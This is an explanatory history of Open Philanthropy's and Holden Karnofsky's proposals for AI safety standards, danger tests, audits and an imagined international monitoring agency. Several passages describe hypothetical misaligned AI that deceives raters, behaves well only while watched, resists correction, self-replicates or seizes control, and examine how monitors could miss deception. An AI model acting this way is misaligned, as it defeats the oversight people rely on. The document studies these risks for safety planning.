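# Safety standards and monitoring in philanthropic plans to reduce AI risk

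## The funders and the vocabulary

A safety standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is a published set of conditions that a developer has agreed to meet or must meet by law. A typical condition requires the developer to test each new system for some dangerous ability and hold the system back until protections against that ability exist. In a series of essays in 2022 and 2023, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that such standards could lower the risk of a catastrophe from AI. He also named three other kinds of useful work: research on getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, AI companies that behave carefully, and information security strong enough to prevent the theft of powerful systems. Companies would adopt the standards voluntarily at first. Governments would later write them into law, and states would eventually have to enforce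 them across borders.

### Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, an organisation that Karnofsky co-founded to find charities with well-supported results and recommend them to donors. According to GiveWell (2017), the project began as a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and became an independent organisation in June 2017. Moskovitz had co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and most of the money Open Philanthropy gave away came from the couple's fortune. It began making AI grants in 2015. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give more than $4 billion across all causes, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

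From mid-2021 two co-chief executives ran Open Philanthropy. Alexander Berger oversaw more than half of the staff and the giving, mainly in global health and animal welfare. Karnofsky oversaw the "longtermist" grants, which were justified chiefly by their effect on the distant future. These went to AI risk, preventing pandemics, and building up effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. According to the Carnegie Endowment's profile *Holden Karnofsky*, he is married to the president of the AI company Anthropic and through her has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies were obvious candidates for the standards he proposed.

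The amount that went to AI is less clear. Berger, in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, put total grants at over $650 million in 2022, up from roughly $400 million in 2021, but gave no separate figure for AI. He wrote that longtermist causes had received about 30 per cent of all grants through 2022, so the share for AI risk was smaller. Charities that GiveWell recommends were allocated $350 million in 2022, which leaves about $300 million for AI and every other cause. Few private donors spent comparable sums on AI risk, and the field was small enough that one funder's opinion of what was useful mattered a great deal.

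### Misaligned AI

The danger Karnofsky had most in mind was misaligned AI, meaning a system that works towards something other than what its designers intended. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Software adjusts billions of numbers inside a neural network until the outputs score well, for instance in the ratings of human judges. The score is an imperfect stand-in for what the developers want. Training on judges' approval, for example, can produce a system whose answers look right to the judges even when they are wrong.

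A misaligned chatbot may give a bad answer. The worry was about far more capable systems that could plan over months, write software and run copies of themselves. Money and computing power help with almost any aim, and interruption hinders it, so a misaligned system of that kind could end up acquiring resources and resisting correction. It could also behave well during tests to avoid interruption, which is a problem for any plan that relies on testing. In 2022 this was an argument about systems that nobody had built.

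Open Philanthropy used the term "transformative AI" for AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2016, it estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. It also thought the most likely outcomes were good.

### Standards, evaluations, audits and monitoring

Other industries settled the basic vocabulary long ago, and a child's car seat illustrates most of it. A *safety standard* for car seats sets conditions, such as how far a child's head may travel forward in a crash. In an *evaluation*, a laboratory straps a dummy into a seat on a sled, stops the sled abruptly and measures what happens to the dummy. In an *audit*, someone from outside the company visits the factory and checks its records and assembly line to see whether the seats it ships match the one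 that passed the test. *Monitoring* covers the whole market. Inspectors buy seats from shops and websites to see whether they still meet the standard, and look for sellers whose seats were never tested.

For AI, the test that matters most is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a system can do something that could lead to catastrophe, such as copying itself to new computers and surviving there without human help. A developer may run the test itself or hand the job to a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that runs or checks it. Monitoring again has two halves: checking that developers who signed up to a standard keep to it, and finding the company or government project that ignores it. (Engineers also use "monitoring" for watching the outputs of a running system. That is a separate activity.)

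Many countries require by law that car seats meet a standard. That makes the standard a regulation, and the state can fine the seller or remove the product from sale. Other standards are voluntary. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes one for environmental management, ISO 14001, and a factory can legally operate without it. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, counted over 360,000 ISO 14001 certificates in 171 countries in 2017, although certification can cost more than $100,000 per facility. Firms paid because the certificate improved their standing with regulators and customers, and they had to let auditors in to get it. So even a voluntary standard can constrain firms. It can also become law later, when a legislature refers to it, and well before that a large customer can require it in a contract or an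 insurer can charge less to firms that follow it.

Cihon also distinguished standards that every firm gains by following from standards that need enforcement, and this distinction bears on everything Karnofsky later proposed. He called the first kind "network standards". They need no policing, since a maker of shipping containers that chose its own dimensions would have containers that fit nobody's ships, and a Wi-Fi router with a private protocol would connect to nothing. Pollution rules are of the second kind, because each firm saves money by ignoring them while its competitors obey. Cihon modelled this case as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. These standards need an institution to write them and another to enforce them. AI safety standards are mostly of this kind, because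 a developer that delays a product for safety testing bears the cost itself, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

### An idea from 2019

Peter Cihon published his report in April 2019, when he was a research affiliate at the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He wanted to persuade AI researchers that they had overlooked international standards as a tool. ISO and its counterpart for electrical technology already had a joint committee on AI, and the engineers' association IEEE was drafting standards on ethics in autonomous systems. The leading AI laboratories had hardly noticed. Among them, only Google and Microsoft sat on the American committee that fed into the ISO work, and none sat on the British one.

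His recommendations came to four:

1. AI laboratories should learn how standards bodies work, by hiring people who know or by working with organisations that do.
2. Researchers should join the committees already at work, or draft standards elsewhere and hand them over once they are mature, as Adobe did with the PDF format.
3. Others should study both what an AI standard ought to contain and how standards spread in practice.
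4. Developers should use standards to spread a culture of safety, for example through a checklist built into the software with which researchers train models.

Cihon also sketched two standards of his own, one for a safety process and one for measuring what AI systems can do. In the simplest version of the safety process, researchers would fill in a checklist before starting a project, covering a precise specification, the steps taken to make the system robust, and the methods for checking its behaviour. A fuller version would sort projects into risk categories, assign precautions to each category, certify laboratories that followed them and monitor the riskiest work, perhaps by tracking in real time who was using large amounts of computing hardware. AI companies later published policies with a similar structure. The measurement standard was meant to let different countries judge a system's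 danger in the same way. Cihon had in mind broad sets of tasks, not yet tests for particular catastrophic abilities, and he conceded that no such standard could advance faster than the underlying research.

Cihon acknowledged the weak points. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade pushes member states towards international standards, which gives ISO much of its reach. But the agreement covers products and the processes for making them, not research inside a laboratory. That gap matters for misaligned AI because a dangerous system could do harm before its developer sells anything. He knew of no precedent for standards governing fundamental research, and he expected none to appear without a deliberate push from the AI community. He also noted that ISO 14001, despite its many certificates, had not solved the larger environmental problems.

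His more hopeful mechanism relied on big companies. A multinational that has to meet a rule in one large market often finds it cheaper to follow the rule everywhere, so it has a reason to want its rivals bound by it too. When the United States restricted ozone-depleting chemicals, the chemical company DuPont lobbied for a worldwide ban. This is a good example, but it starts with a government that has already legislated, and it offers little help with how a voluntary standard becomes law.

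### What Open Philanthropy funded before 2022

Open Philanthropy knew this part of Oxford well and had funded work there, but standards barely figured in its own account of its grantmaking. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser described the programme he led in the winter of 2020–21. He defined AI governance as the norms, laws, policies and institutions that affect how AI turns out for society. He said the grants tended to support research on how AI might develop and which policies would help, advocacy for the few goals that already looked sound, training and scholarships for people entering the field, and advice to governments and companies. The word "standards" occurs once, in passing, where he worries that tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might end up favouring AI development in states with lower safety standards.

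Muehlhauser's difficulty was "sign uncertainty", meaning that for many policies he could not tell whether success would make the world safer or more dangerous. This worry explains a lot about the programme. He illustrated its effect in a footnote to Open Philanthropy's original copy of the post. Suppose a grant of $1 million has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 a unit. If there is also a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20 units and the cost doubles to $50,000 a unit. On that reasoning, a funder should not push for any particular rule until it is fairly sure the rule would make the world safer, and Muehlhauser had no settled list of goals that met this test.

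Another footnote to the post lists 37 grants that Open Philanthropy made from 2015 to 2020 at least partly for AI governance. Muehlhauser judged that 22 of them went almost entirely to that purpose. The recipients include think tanks, university centres, a careers charity and, in 2017, OpenAI, but no standards body. The work most similar to the later plan is a pair of reports on "assurance", meaning grounds for confidence that an AI system will behave as intended, which Open Philanthropy funded in 2020. Muehlhauser praised both in a list of work he had found helpful. The list does not include Cihon's report.

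### November 2022

Two events in the same month changed the conditions under which Karnofsky was writing. The first was the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange owned largely by Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter of effective altruism. The FTX Foundation had quickly become a major funder of the same longtermist causes as Open Philanthropy. It had given away $160 million by September 2022, according to *Forbes*, and *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* estimates that perhaps 50 to 80 per cent of that, or roughly $80 million to $130 million, was longtermist. Bankman-Fried and other FTX employees had also led a $580 million investment in Anthropic.

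Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it now expected many of the FTX foundation's grantees to turn to it for support. Its own available assets had also lost almost half their value during 2022, partly because Meta's share price fell. Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would pause most new longtermist commitments, including AI grants, while it worked out how much more selective it had to be. It would honour existing promises and still make some urgent grants.

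The pause lasted until about the end of December, and Karnofsky announced its end on 30 January 2023. By then, his team leads had ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX's funders, by asking which of any two they would keep if they could keep only one. They then divided the ranking into tiers and set a bar for funding. Grants in the top four tiers, about 40 per cent of the past money, would still qualify. Including the fifth tier, which would qualify under some conditions, raised this to about 70 per cent. Karnofsky's best guess for the share that would qualify was 55 per cent. New work such as standards therefore had to clear a bar that close to half of the organisation's recent longtermist spending would have missed.

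The second event, in the middle of the pause, was OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November, which let anyone with a web browser hold a conversation with a large language model. Journalists had already begun to take an interest. According to Berger's review of the year, Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher, spoke to *The New York Times* about AI progress in August 2022 and again in December.

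The shortage of money was temporary. Karnofsky had expected longtermist spending to stay level or rise despite the higher bar, because so many good projects had lost their other funder. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, put Open Philanthropy's annual giving across all causes at more than $750 million. By then Karnofsky had stepped back from running the organization. He went on leave on 8 March 2023 to work on safety standards for AI.

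## The essays of 2022 and early 2023: danger tests, company pledges and a monitoring agency

A problem with grantmaking led Karnofsky to standards. He thought AI might transform the world within decades, but he found it hard to say what anyone should do about it, because an action that helps if events unfold one way can do harm if they unfold another way. Muehlhauser had run into the same difficulty with policy. In August 2022 Karnofsky tried to get around it with an approach he called "nearcasting".

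### Nearcasting and Magma

A nearcast is an attempt to answer strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives in a world much like today's. Karnofsky took the name from "nowcasts" such as FiveThirtyEight's, which estimated who would win an election held that day, an easier question than who would win the real election months later. He also thought it made sense to think in advance about transformative AI arriving soon, because people would then have very little time to react. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight.

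Karnofsky's imagined AI company, Magma, came from an essay by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. Magma's leaders have good reason to think that within a year they can build AI able to automate scientific research. They would train it, roughly speaking, by giving it a thumbs up or a thumbs down on a huge variety of tasks. Magma is far enough ahead that it can hold a system back for six months to two years of safety work before a competitor is likely to release something comparable. Karnofsky admitted that such an abrupt jump from today's world to transformative AI was a key way in which real events would probably differ from the story.

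Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, wrote that Magma must balance action risk, the risk that it causes a catastrophe by releasing a misaligned system, against inaction risk, the risk that a less careful developer releases one while Magma holds back. He argued that Magma should therefore try to build systems that are both powerful and safe, and use them to make the rest of the world harder to harm.

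The same essay contains an early version of the danger tests that he later wanted standards to require. Ordinary testing might miss a system that behaves well only while people are watching, so Magma would sometimes take work that had already passed its checks, such as code, and spend a hundred times the usual effort examining it. It could also put an AI system in a virtual environment that it could seize, after promising to spend $10 million running the environment and then shut everything down whatever happened. Since Magma would not punish a takeover, a system inclined to seize control would have a reason to reveal this there. If a test like this found a problem, Magma should look for better methods and warn others, because training away the particular fault might only teach the system to hide it.

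Karnofsky doubted that commercial motives would lead companies to take this much care. Many of the measures would keep reducing risk well past the point where they helped make a useful product, so a company that went no further could end up with something safe enough to sell but still catastrophic later. In September 2022 he added to his scenario an outside body that could hold companies to a higher standard.

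### IAIA, the imagined agency

He called it IAIA, for International AI Agency, after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. IAIA would track projects that were close to transformative AI and censure the dangerous ones or get them shut down. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to an agency backed by a treaty.

As a nonprofit, IAIA could inspect an AI company only with the company's permission, while as a regulator it could demand access. In either case its main asset would be informal legitimacy, with staff so good and recommendations so well argued that governments would follow them by default. Legal recognition would mainly save time. The United States Congress, for example, might authorise the executive branch in advance to act on any formal recommendation from IAIA. For the most part, Karnofsky did not imagine an agency that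 had to take a fixed action whenever a specified event occurred. This fits oddly with the rest of his programme, because safety standards consist largely of such rules.

IAIA could also reward good behaviour by endorsing companies, which might help them recruit and might lead firms that sell computing power to favour them. Karnofsky speculated that chips could carry features that let outsiders see how a developer was using them, or even switch the chips off. Rival developers might then grant each other that access as part of a deal, much as members of the Treaty on Open Skies agreed to let observation aircraft fly over one another's territory.

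What IAIA would do changes over the three phases of the story:

- **Before anyone has a system that is both transformative and reliably aligned.** IAIA tries to know the state of every major project, including how close it is to dangerous abilities and what safety testing it does. It presses companies to take adequate precautions, first through discussion and endorsements and then, if it has the power, through penalties or closure. It checks their defences against theft, passes on safety techniques and helps rivals to make deals. Karnofsky described all this as getting other projects to act like Magma.
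- **Once Magma has such a system, while less careful developers are still at work.** IAIA can now use Magma's methods as a yardstick. It might require any system above a certain level of ability to do as well in alignment tests as if its developer had used the best known techniques. It might require security audits, even of governments, and insist that developers let AI monitors look for misaligned systems. States that refused inspection might lose access to Magma's products.
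- **Once misaligned AI is no longer much of a threat anywhere.** The main danger now comes from people who use advanced technology to seize power. If IAIA's mandate stretched that far, it might broker an agreement about who governs which parts of the world.

Karnofsky assumed that Magma and IAIA were competent and well-meaning and trusted each other, a set-up he called relatively rosy. It is most optimistic in the final phase, where he allowed that a company like Magma might help some beneficial coalition to dominate global affairs. A government that read this passage would have a reason to distrust the company and perhaps the agency too.

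He held some drastic measures in reserve for the first two phases. Safety techniques might stop working as systems grew stronger, careless developers might pull ahead, or a few dangerous systems might be able to do catastrophic damage even when safe ones had several times their resources. IAIA might then recommend, or order if it had the authority, that governments suppress AI development by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and a credible threat of military force. He cited as precedents the suppression of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and of chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. Governments phased out the ozone-depleting chemicals with the help of firms such as DuPont, but several states still have nuclear weapons.

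Karnofsky recognised that even asking for such measures was risky, because a government that heard AI was dangerous enough to justify force might decide to build the most advanced systems before its rivals did. He also considered a case where Magma deploys a system with a real chance of causing catastrophe because it believes others are about to deploy something worse. He wanted a high bar for doing this, since any developer will be inclined to think the world is better off if it acts first.

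His advice for 2022 was much more modest. He wrote that work towards something like IAIA should arguably have begun already, but he did not think it was a good idea to push for an actual regulator yet. The groundwork he had in mind included methods for monitoring AI projects worldwide and for judging how dangerous a system is, as well as people experienced in gathering research information from several competing laboratories and making it useful to governments. Both the idea and the name have lasted. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposed an International AI Agency that would start by evaluating the most advanced systems and would begin to monitor compliance only in its fourth phase.

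### The route from tests to treaties

The nearcasts described an agency but not how the world might come to have one. Karnofsky offered a path in December 2022, in a shorter essay for general readers called *Racing Through a Minefield*. He divided developers and governments into cautious actors, who take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously, and incautious ones, who do not. He hoped that the cautious ones together would always have the power to contain the others, and global monitoring was one of six ways to achieve that. It would come about in five stages:

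1. Researchers develop a reasonable set of tests for whether an AI system might be dangerous.
2. The leading AI companies commit themselves not to build or deploy a system that is dangerous according to such a test.
3. Newer companies feel "soft pressure" to make the same commitment, because a refusal would put off potential employees and investors.
4. Governments eventually write similar principles into regulations and enforceable treaties.
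5. Governments monitor for dangerous projects at home and abroad, paying particular attention to any that use huge amounts of computing power and have not volunteered information about their safety practices.

No set of danger tests existed, and Karnofsky gave a strong reason in the same essay to expect that one would be hard to make. When developers train a system to stop behaving badly, they may teach it to behave badly only when nobody can stop it. He called this the King Lear problem, after the king who had to judge from his daughters' behavior while he held power how they would treat him once they held it.

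Company pledges had a partial precedent in Google's 2018 promise not to design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies meant mainly to injure people. Karnofsky argued that making a promise public makes it harder for people inside the company to break it. But Google's promise concerned the purpose of a product, which is fairly easy to see. Keeping a promise not to deploy dangerous systems depends on finding out what a system might do, and the company that made the promise would be doing the checking. Google dropped the weapons promise from its published principles in February 2025.

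He gave no example of an adoption cascade, in which adoption spreads from a few leaders to the rest of the industry. The nearest example in this history is the environmental standard ISO 14001, but firms that adopted it could keep selling their products, while an AI company that kept its pledge might have to withhold its best one. The pressure would also work only as long as the people AI companies wanted to hire, and the people whose money they wanted, cared about the pledge.

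The step into law is the least developed part of Karnofsky's plan. Governments have often turned voluntary standards into regulation, so it was reasonable to think they might do so again. But he did not explain what would move a legislature to act or why rival states would sign a treaty. Each state would need some assurance that the other was complying, and each would be giving up a possible military and commercial advantage.

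State monitoring has the strongest precedent. The United States already watches other countries for signs of nuclear weapons programmes without asking permission, and Karnofsky listed sanctions, cyberwarfare and military attack among the ways it might try to stop one. The comparison is imperfect because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, while anyone who steals a finished AI system can copy it like any other file. Training a new frontier system does take a great many chips, which is presumably why he proposed monitoring computing power. That would help find a large project but do little to find a stolen system. If catastrophe seemed imminent, he saw this kind of monitoring as one of the main hopes, with governments acting on limited information. They could act without waiting for the pledges or the treaties, but without agreed tests they would be using force based on their own guesses.

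### The essays of February 2023

Karnofsky restated the route in *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, on his blog Cold Takes. He called it "slightly modified", but one change was substantial. In the December version, companies would promise not to deploy a system that a test had shown to be dangerous. In the February version, they would promise not to build or deploy a system unless they could convincingly demonstrate that it was safe, which moves the burden of proof onto the developer. If nobody has a good test, a company could release anything under the December promise but should hold back under the February one. Karnofsky conceded that there would be a lot of room for judgement about what counts as a demonstration, but he thought it would still help a good deal if companies agreed in advance that certain kinds of evidence were not good enough.

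The other changes made the route more tentative. The sequence no longer included the development of tests. Pressure on newer companies, previously stated without qualification, became something they "could" feel, and regulations and treaties likewise became possibilities.

He also gave standards a more ambitious purpose than he had in December, when he wrote that partial monitoring could gain time. He now argued that standards could change companies' financial incentives. If a company cannot sell a system until it has shown that the system is safe and secure against thieves, research on safety and security helps it make money. He thought an imperfect regime could bring much of this benefit, even without an international agreement. This would weaken the incentive to defect in Cihon's prisoner's dilemma, although someone would still have to enforce the standard against companies that ignore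 it.

Later in the essay, Karnofsky listed jobs that barely existed yet. One was to develop the missing tests by working out which observations would show that AI systems were becoming dangerous. He suggested starting with why people believed current systems were safe, by asking what specifically those systems could not do and how anyone would know when that changed. Another job was to decide how to restrict a system once it had dangerous potential, and what a company must show before the restrictions were loosened. He expected later jobs for outside auditors, whose independence would reduce conflicts of interest. Companies and nonprofits had begun some of this work, but he warned that newcomers were unlikely to find much mentorship.

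Research on the threat itself could help win support for standards. Karnofsky compared it to giving mice cancer to study treatments. Researchers could carefully train an AI system to deceive people, learn what kind of training produces deception, and see whether existing safety techniques remove it. A clear demonstration might persuade more people that standards were necessary, though the research might also show that the threat was low. Karnofsky wrote that there were not yet many obvious places to donate, but he guessed that this would change.

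Later that month he wrote about what AI companies could do, and described a standard more concretely than he had before. A developer would name an ability that would make its system dangerous and state which safety and security measures it would take if it observed that ability. Companies could draft such rules themselves, consult others who were drafting them, and go further than the law required. They could also decide in advance when they would stop training more powerful systems and whom they would tell, and prepare employees and investors for decisions that would cost money. He was wary of companies that released their models openly, partly because this could make standards harder to enforce. He discussed governments in a separate essay.

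Yet he thought company commitments should generally be non-binding, because nobody could foresee the future in enough detail to write good binding ones. He thought a promise would still make a company more likely to do the right thing when that was less profitable. This is reasonable for a company's first attempt at a rule, but it weakens the adoption cascade. If the leaders can revise their promises whenever keeping them becomes expensive, newcomers give up little by joining, and rivals have little reason to slow down. In a footnote he disclosed his wife's equity in Anthropic and OpenAI.

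A reader commenting on the essay objected that the most helpful thing AI companies could do was to shut down their AI research. The reply was that partial progress toward a shutdown would be worse than none if it slowed only the relatively cautious companies. The same worry applies to a burdensome voluntary standard while only the careful companies have signed it.

### The odds for Magma

Two outsiders, Eli Lifland and Charlotte Siegmann, assessed the August nearcast with feedback from Karnofsky. Lifland put the chance that Magma would avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 25 per cent, and Siegmann put it at 56 per cent. They guessed that after a few months of full-time thought their estimates might fall between 10 and 50 per cent and between 42 and 78 per cent, respectively.

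Lifland reached his figure by adding up the chances of several routes to success. He gave 10 per cent to some unforeseen theoretical insight and 5 per cent to each of three more specific routes, such as learning to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings and then rewriting them. Siegmann thought there was a 10 to 60 per cent chance that AI systems would do what their operators intended without months of extra work. If they did not, she gave Magma a 50 per cent chance of having useful AI assistants for its safety research. She put its chance of avoiding disaster at 50 to 90 per cent with those assistants and 10 per cent without them.

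Lifland and Siegmann disagreed most sharply with Karnofsky about detection. Karnofsky had argued that even a small increase in the odds of catching deceptive behaviour could make deception much less worthwhile for an AI system. In their counterexample, supervisors believe that they catch half of all deceptions and double the penalty to make up for the half they miss, but they actually catch one in twenty. Suppose the system earns 1 point for work that passes and loses 2 when caught. Deception would lose it half a point on average if the supervisors were right, but it actually gains 0.85 points. A penalty of 19 points would cancel the gain, but if the supervisors also wrongly condemn one honest action in twenty, honest work would earn nothing on average either. Safety standards can fail in the same two ways, because a test may miss most dangerous systems and clear them for release, or flag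 harmless ones so often that companies have a reason to abandon it.

Lifland and Siegmann also wanted to estimate the effect of doubling the work on AI risk, but found it easier to imagine losing half of the people doing it, with abler people counting for more. Lifland estimated that this would remove 3 per cent of the chance of success, and Siegmann 0.4 per cent. Applied to their own odds, the loss would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 75.75 per cent for Lifland, and from 44 to about 44.2 per cent for Siegmann. Lifland thought most of the variation came from how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody controls.

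On these figures, Karnofsky was right that taking the risk more seriously would reduce it, but the reduction is small even for a very large increase in effort. If the effect is proportional, a donor who enlarged the field by 1 per cent would lower the risk by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. This need not deter a donor who thinks in terms of expected lives, because with eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of human extinction by 0.0075 percentage points is equivalent to saving 600,000 lives in expectation. But the chance that a particular grant does harm, which was Muehlhauser's worry about policy work, can easily outweigh a reduction this small.

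The estimates also take as given several things that standards are supposed to change. They assume that Magma is fairly cautious and has at least six months available, and Lifland said he might be significantly more pessimistic otherwise. They include no figure for the value of IAIA, of pledges by other companies or of a law that gave everyone more time. The number of people now working on AI risk also doesn't reflect the effort companies would make if a standard required it.

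Lifland and Siegmann suggested that Magma should put more weight on cooperation. If one company has a 10 per cent chance of producing a well-aligned system and its rival has a 4 per cent chance, then more than half the time the first company will conclude from its tests that its own chance has fallen below 4 per cent and that the rival's attempt is the better bet. They therefore proposed that leading laboratories agree in advance to deploy whichever company's system proved the most aligned, and perhaps use the test results to persuade governments to regulate. They roughly guessed that helping other careful developers and reaching such an agreement would take between one and 36 months, even in the most favourable 0.5 to 10 per cent of scenarios.

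## The June 2023 playbook and the case for standards within it

Karnofsky made his fullest case for safety standards in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, published on 6 June 2023, three months into his leave from Open Philanthropy. The essay covered all four kinds of work he favoured and answered the main objections to each. He said that little of it was new and that he had drawn heavily on conversations with others, especially the researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman. But he did not think most people who worried about AI already agreed with him. In his view, they paid little attention to standards or information security, and many thought that even a careful AI company did more harm than good.

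### A playbook instead of a plan

When people asked Karnofsky for a plan to avoid a catastrophe from misaligned AI, he sometimes answered that he had a playbook instead. In his usage, a plan suits a goal, such as starting a company, that people will certainly miss if they do nothing and will reach only if several particular things go right. A playbook is a set of measures that each help a little if they go fairly well and a lot if they go very well, even when people neglect the others. People can try several and do more of whatever works.

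The difference between a plan and a playbook matters to a funder. If a plan has four steps, each with an even chance of success, and needs all of them, it works one time in sixteen. If one step fails, the money spent on the other three achieves nothing. In a playbook, a grant for testing AI systems has some value even if work on information security fails. Karnofsky could therefore advise most people to choose whichever of the four kinds of work suited them best, although he had his own opinions about which needed more attention.

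This advice makes sense only if disaster is not already almost certain. Karnofsky had argued that it was not in a March 2023 essay, "Success without dignity". The title was a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote in 2022 that humanity's chances were so poor that people working on AI risk should think of themselves as helping it die with dignity. Yudkowsky pictured the chance of survival as a logistic curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. On such a curve, a given amount of progress multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Doubling the odds raises a 50 per cent chance of survival to 67 per cent, but a chance of one in 1,000 to only about two in 1,000. Karnofsky thought the world was not at the bottom of the curve, so incremental work could still make a real difference.

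### Surviving by luck

Karnofsky put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10 per cent even if the field working on the problem stopped growing and nobody in it had a surprising insight. His story of how this might happen has two parts.

In the first, developers build AI systems about as capable as people, and the systems turn out to be safe enough. Training on human ratings may teach a system to do what its raters intend. Or it may teach the system to want power but cooperate because it is too weak to take over. Much depends on whether the raters notice when a system cheats, for instance by faking the accounts when told to make money. Developers can reduce this risk with fairly unglamorous measures, such as training a second AI system to find fault with the first.

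In the second part, the people who have safe systems must stop others from releasing dangerous ones. They would have a lot of help by then, because developers can copy an AI system as often as their hardware allows. In a podcast interview published that July, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky imagined these copies doing the equivalent of thousands of years of safety research in a few months. (Two thousand years of work in three months would take 8,000 copies working at human speed.) They might find a cheap way to align more powerful systems, or show the danger so clearly that governments impose standards. Karnofsky said there was a lot to hate about this idea because it leaves the hardest work until the world is at its most chaotic, but he thought it could succeed.

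He knew of three common objections to this story. AI might leap far past human ability before anyone had a safe human-level system to help them. It might be hard to build even a human-level system that lacked dangerous ambitions. Or a few misaligned systems might be able to cause a catastrophe even if safe ones greatly outnumbered them. Karnofsky thought each of these was less than 50 per cent likely. But if each had a 40 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, there would be a 78 per cent chance that at least one was. The playbook can still be worth following when the odds of success are poor, as long as people can improve them.

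One of his reasons for hope has weakened. The leading systems of early 2023 had learned mostly by predicting text, with only a little training on ratings or results, which he considered relatively favourable. He guessed that this balance would get worse, and developers have since come to rely much more on training that rewards results.

Karnofsky expected society's handling of AI risk to look disastrous up close, with standards that companies could game and security full of holes. He thought it might still help, as a torn bed net may still protect the person under it from malaria. In June 2023, he took the same view of standards.

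### Four kinds of work

For each kind of work, Karnofsky described what modest success would achieve, what great success would achieve, and why people doubted it.

| Kind of work | Modest success | Great success | A main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Training offers AI systems fewer chances to score well by deceiving people | Someone finds a method that is cheap and still works on systems far beyond human ability | AI may become very powerful before anyone has a safe human-level system |
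| Standards and monitoring | Leading companies follow a weak voluntary standard | Governments adopt the standard and enforce it abroad | Careful developers slow down and careless ones overtake them |
| A successful, careful AI company | It pays for safety work and sets an example | It gains a lead of several months and spends the time on safety | Nobody has a failsafe way to judge whether its leaders deserve trust |
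| Information security | Even a state finds it difficult to steal a powerful system | Little more, unless someone builds an environment that can hold a misaligned system | Determined thieves may get in anyway |

Alignment research can win support for standards by demonstrating the danger, as Karnofsky had written in February. In the playbook, he gave the example of an AI system that misbehaves, improves under training and then appears to behave very well. A researcher looks inside it and finds that it still examines every situation for a chance to misbehave unnoticed. Karnofsky thought a single really convincing case like this could make a big difference. One reader commented that such a demonstration would immediately make them want to stop everything, and guessed that many others would feel the same. The comment is some evidence of how people who read long essays on AI risk would react,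 but not much evidence of how legislators would.

Standards in turn give companies a commercial reason to pay for alignment research, a point Karnofsky had also made in February. A careful company can fund work on standards and try out safety practices. He thought companies would much more readily copy a practice that already worked elsewhere than invent their own. In the interview he added that a company with some of the most powerful systems would be one of the first places to look for people who could design danger tests.

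Information security matters because a company may obey a standard and hold back a dangerous system, but a thief who steals that system has not agreed to the standard. Karnofsky thought that fairly good security could make each attempt at theft take months. A thief might also need the surrounding software and working methods to get the full benefit of a stolen system, and the countries that enforced a standard could retaliate against thieves.

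These connections also make the four kinds of work partly dependent on one another. If security is poor, a standard restrains only the company that obeys it, so money spent on the standard achieves much less. A careful company that must keep up with its rivals may come to resist a strict standard. Each kind of work is useful by itself, but a funder would also have to ask whether the others were going well enough for it to succeed.

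### The example standard

The playbook contains one worked example of a standard, which Karnofsky called very hacky and imperfect, and which he admitted was an oversimplification. It applies to any AI system that seems capable of doing everything needed to replicate by itself outside its developer's control. The developer may not release such a system, or train a significantly larger one, without strong assurances on two points:

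- **Security.** Reputable outside specialists try to break into the company's systems, a method known as penetration testing.
- **Alignment.** The company explains in public why it believes the system does what its designers intend. It must address the main reasons why this is hard to judge, and allow a period for public comment. An outside review might follow.

Karnofsky set a fairly high threshold for replication. A system would meet it if, given its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained neural network), it could plausibly multiply into thousands of copies that controlled tens of millions of dollars and could withstand an attempt by a few private companies to shut them down.

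In the interview, Karnofsky described a test of whether a system can earn money, rent a server, and install a copy of itself there, which then earns money for the next copy. The system would not need to hack anything, since it might earn the money through ordinary phishing scams or small online jobs. A criminal or terrorist could start this process on purpose, so the ability is dangerous even in a system with no goals of its own. It also makes other test results less reliable, because evaluators who find that a system cannot design a biological weapon will not have tested what 10,000 copies can do together.

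A footnote gives three ways to decide whether a system has crossed the threshold. An auditor could decide, or the company could run its own test and let an auditor look for weaknesses in the test. Failing these, the company could decide alone, with only the fear of whistleblowers to deter dishonesty. The last option is much weaker than the first, and a company under commercial pressure would have a strong reason to choose it.

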